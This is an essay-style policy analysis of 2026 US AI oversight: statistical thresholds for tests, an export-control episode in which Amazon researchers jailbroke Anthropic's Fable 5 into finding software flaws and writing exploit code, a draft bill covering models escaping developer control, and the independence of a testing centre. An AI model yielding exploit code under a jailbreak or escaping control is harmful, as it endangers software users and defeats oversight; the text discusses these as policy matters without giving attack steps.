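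Agencies can also base procurement decisions on modest evidence, since a developer they reject can still sell to other customers. For example, an agency could set a maximum hijacking rate for an assistant that reads its email. But governments sometimes exclude suppliers for reasons unrelated to test scores. In February 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over a contract for classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

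When a threshold is set in advance, developers know what to expect and officials find it harder to favour a friendly company. But the threshold has to allow for chance variation in test results. Suppose officials act when a model completes a simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. With ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is 30% would reach the threshold about 15% of the time, and a model whose true rate is 60% would miss it about 17% of the time. With 50 attempts, these error rates fall to less than 1% and about 6%.

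Officials also have to decide how sure they need to be before they act. For example, a month's delay might cost $50 million and prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is as dangerous as they fear. The delay would then be worthwhile if the chance that the model is that dangerous is above 5% ($50 million divided by $1 billion). Tests can help estimate that chance, but officials need other sources for the two dollar figures.

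NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable compulsory system would need the hacking benchmark in the June 2026 executive order as its foundation. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold, but also harder for them to plan a release.

### The June 2026 export controls

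Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

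Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did cite legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as a power over emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm called this use of export controls novel, partly because Commerce had long held that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

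The evidence came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

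Anthropic later tested that claim. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested, including Anthropic's own weaker Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

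However, the tests covered only the examples in the report. Officials also needed to know how much of Mythos 5's extra hacking ability the jailbreak could unlock. Testers could have measured this by choosing tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other public models can't, then using the jailbreak to try to get Fable 5 to do each one. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but gave no figures from a test like this.

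It is unclear what the government had measured. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have held that view and still thought the remaining risk too high, but outsiders can't tell without a published assessment.

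On 18 June, four House members, including H.R. 9363's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had asked Commerce for the technical evaluations behind the order (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

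On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he had decided appropriate safeguards were in place. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear why officials had changed their minds.

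EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that the controls also kept security teams from using the best models to find and fix flaws. A fair assessment would have compared this harm to security with the danger from the jailbreak.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to score the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score uses four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. These criteria would be a useful basis for a threshold, as long as the scores are not simply added up. If each criterion counted for ten points, a jailbreak that added nothing to existing tools could still score 30 out of 40 from the other three. A safer rule would treat any jailbreak with no added ability as low risk, whatever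 its other scores.

### Whether a licensing system now exists

The Center for American Progress argues that the government has in practice created a licensing system. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration cleared the model for a broad launch in July. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

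However, the executive order rules out using its framework as a compulsory licence, and the controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days. Sacks described them as a reluctant last resort against one company. Two cases in a month are weak evidence of a permanent system.

For the most capable American models, though, the critics are probably right about the effect. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its newest products overnight has a strong reason to wait for approval. But the published criteria that a licensing system normally has are missing. Developers can't tell what result would be good enough, and a testing centre can't design a test to answer that question.

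### The leaked Anthropic bill

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power to block models. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case in a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

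The "imminent" requirement would be the hardest part of the test to meet. Suppose 20 groups have access to a dangerous model, each has a 1% chance of attempting a major attack in a given month, and 5% of attempts succeed. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1% a month, or 11% over a year. A judge might well decide that 1% a month is not imminent, although few people would accept an 11% yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. The draft therefore suits emergencies better than steady risks.

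In an emergency, Commerce would need evidence that a particular group was preparing an attack, that the model could help the group complete a step it couldn't complete otherwise, and that the attack would do enough harm. Laboratory tests can mainly provide evidence about the model's contribution. For a biological weapon, the most convincing test might take too long. Active Site's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, so a similar trial that began on the day of a court order would still be running when the 45 days ended. It would be easier to prove that a model had escaped, because network logs could show what it was doing.

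Amazon's evidence from June would probably have failed this test. It concerned a few software flaws that weaker models could also find, and no public information about it suggested a planned attack or $1 billion in damage.

H.R. 9363 could make the government's case even harder. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a developer could argue that Commerce was using the developer's own confidential information to regulate it, which H.R. 9363 forbids. On a plain reading, that protection covers only the company that supplied the information, so Commerce could still use a competitor's report to regulate the developer. That would be odd, since developers often know more about their own models than competitors do.

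Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised the draft's rules for judges. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require judges to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge would already have found an imminent risk of very serious harm.

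The draft would also require independent evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But evaluators wouldn't have to meet any standards, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A judge would have good reason to distrust their reports, whether alarming or reassuring.

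Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. He also reports that the company's head of federal affairs said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants to become law.

### Independence

A court or a foreign government would also want to know whether the centre had a stake in the result. According to the bill's official title, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the centre's purpose is to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would choose the milestones for comparing countries and decide what to publish.

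Lutnick has already cited the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence that America leads. The assessment supports that claim on hacking, but its warning about weakly defended company networks is arguably more urgent for American businesses.

The centre could bias its reports without falsifying any scores by publishing only the comparisons in which America led. If it wanted a bigger budget, it might instead emphasise China's progress.

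H.R. 9363 has some safeguards. Publications must go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, which should catch technical mistakes. But the requirement applies only as far as the director considers it "practicable and appropriate", and it doesn't stop the director from withholding a report. The director may also work with similar institutes abroad. UK AISI could repeat a test and publish the result itself if it had access to the model.

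The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, has no regulatory power either. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could investigate independently, including when the department's decisions might have contributed to an accident. The board publishes its findings, and the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days. Congress could give the new centre a similar right to a reply from the Commerce Secretary. A serious finding would then be harder to ignore, although no one would be required to act on it.

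Statistical agencies protect themselves partly by announcing release dates well in advance. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, but the figures were already public. The centre could do the same without a change in the law by announcing at the start of each year which comparisons it will run and when it will publish the results.
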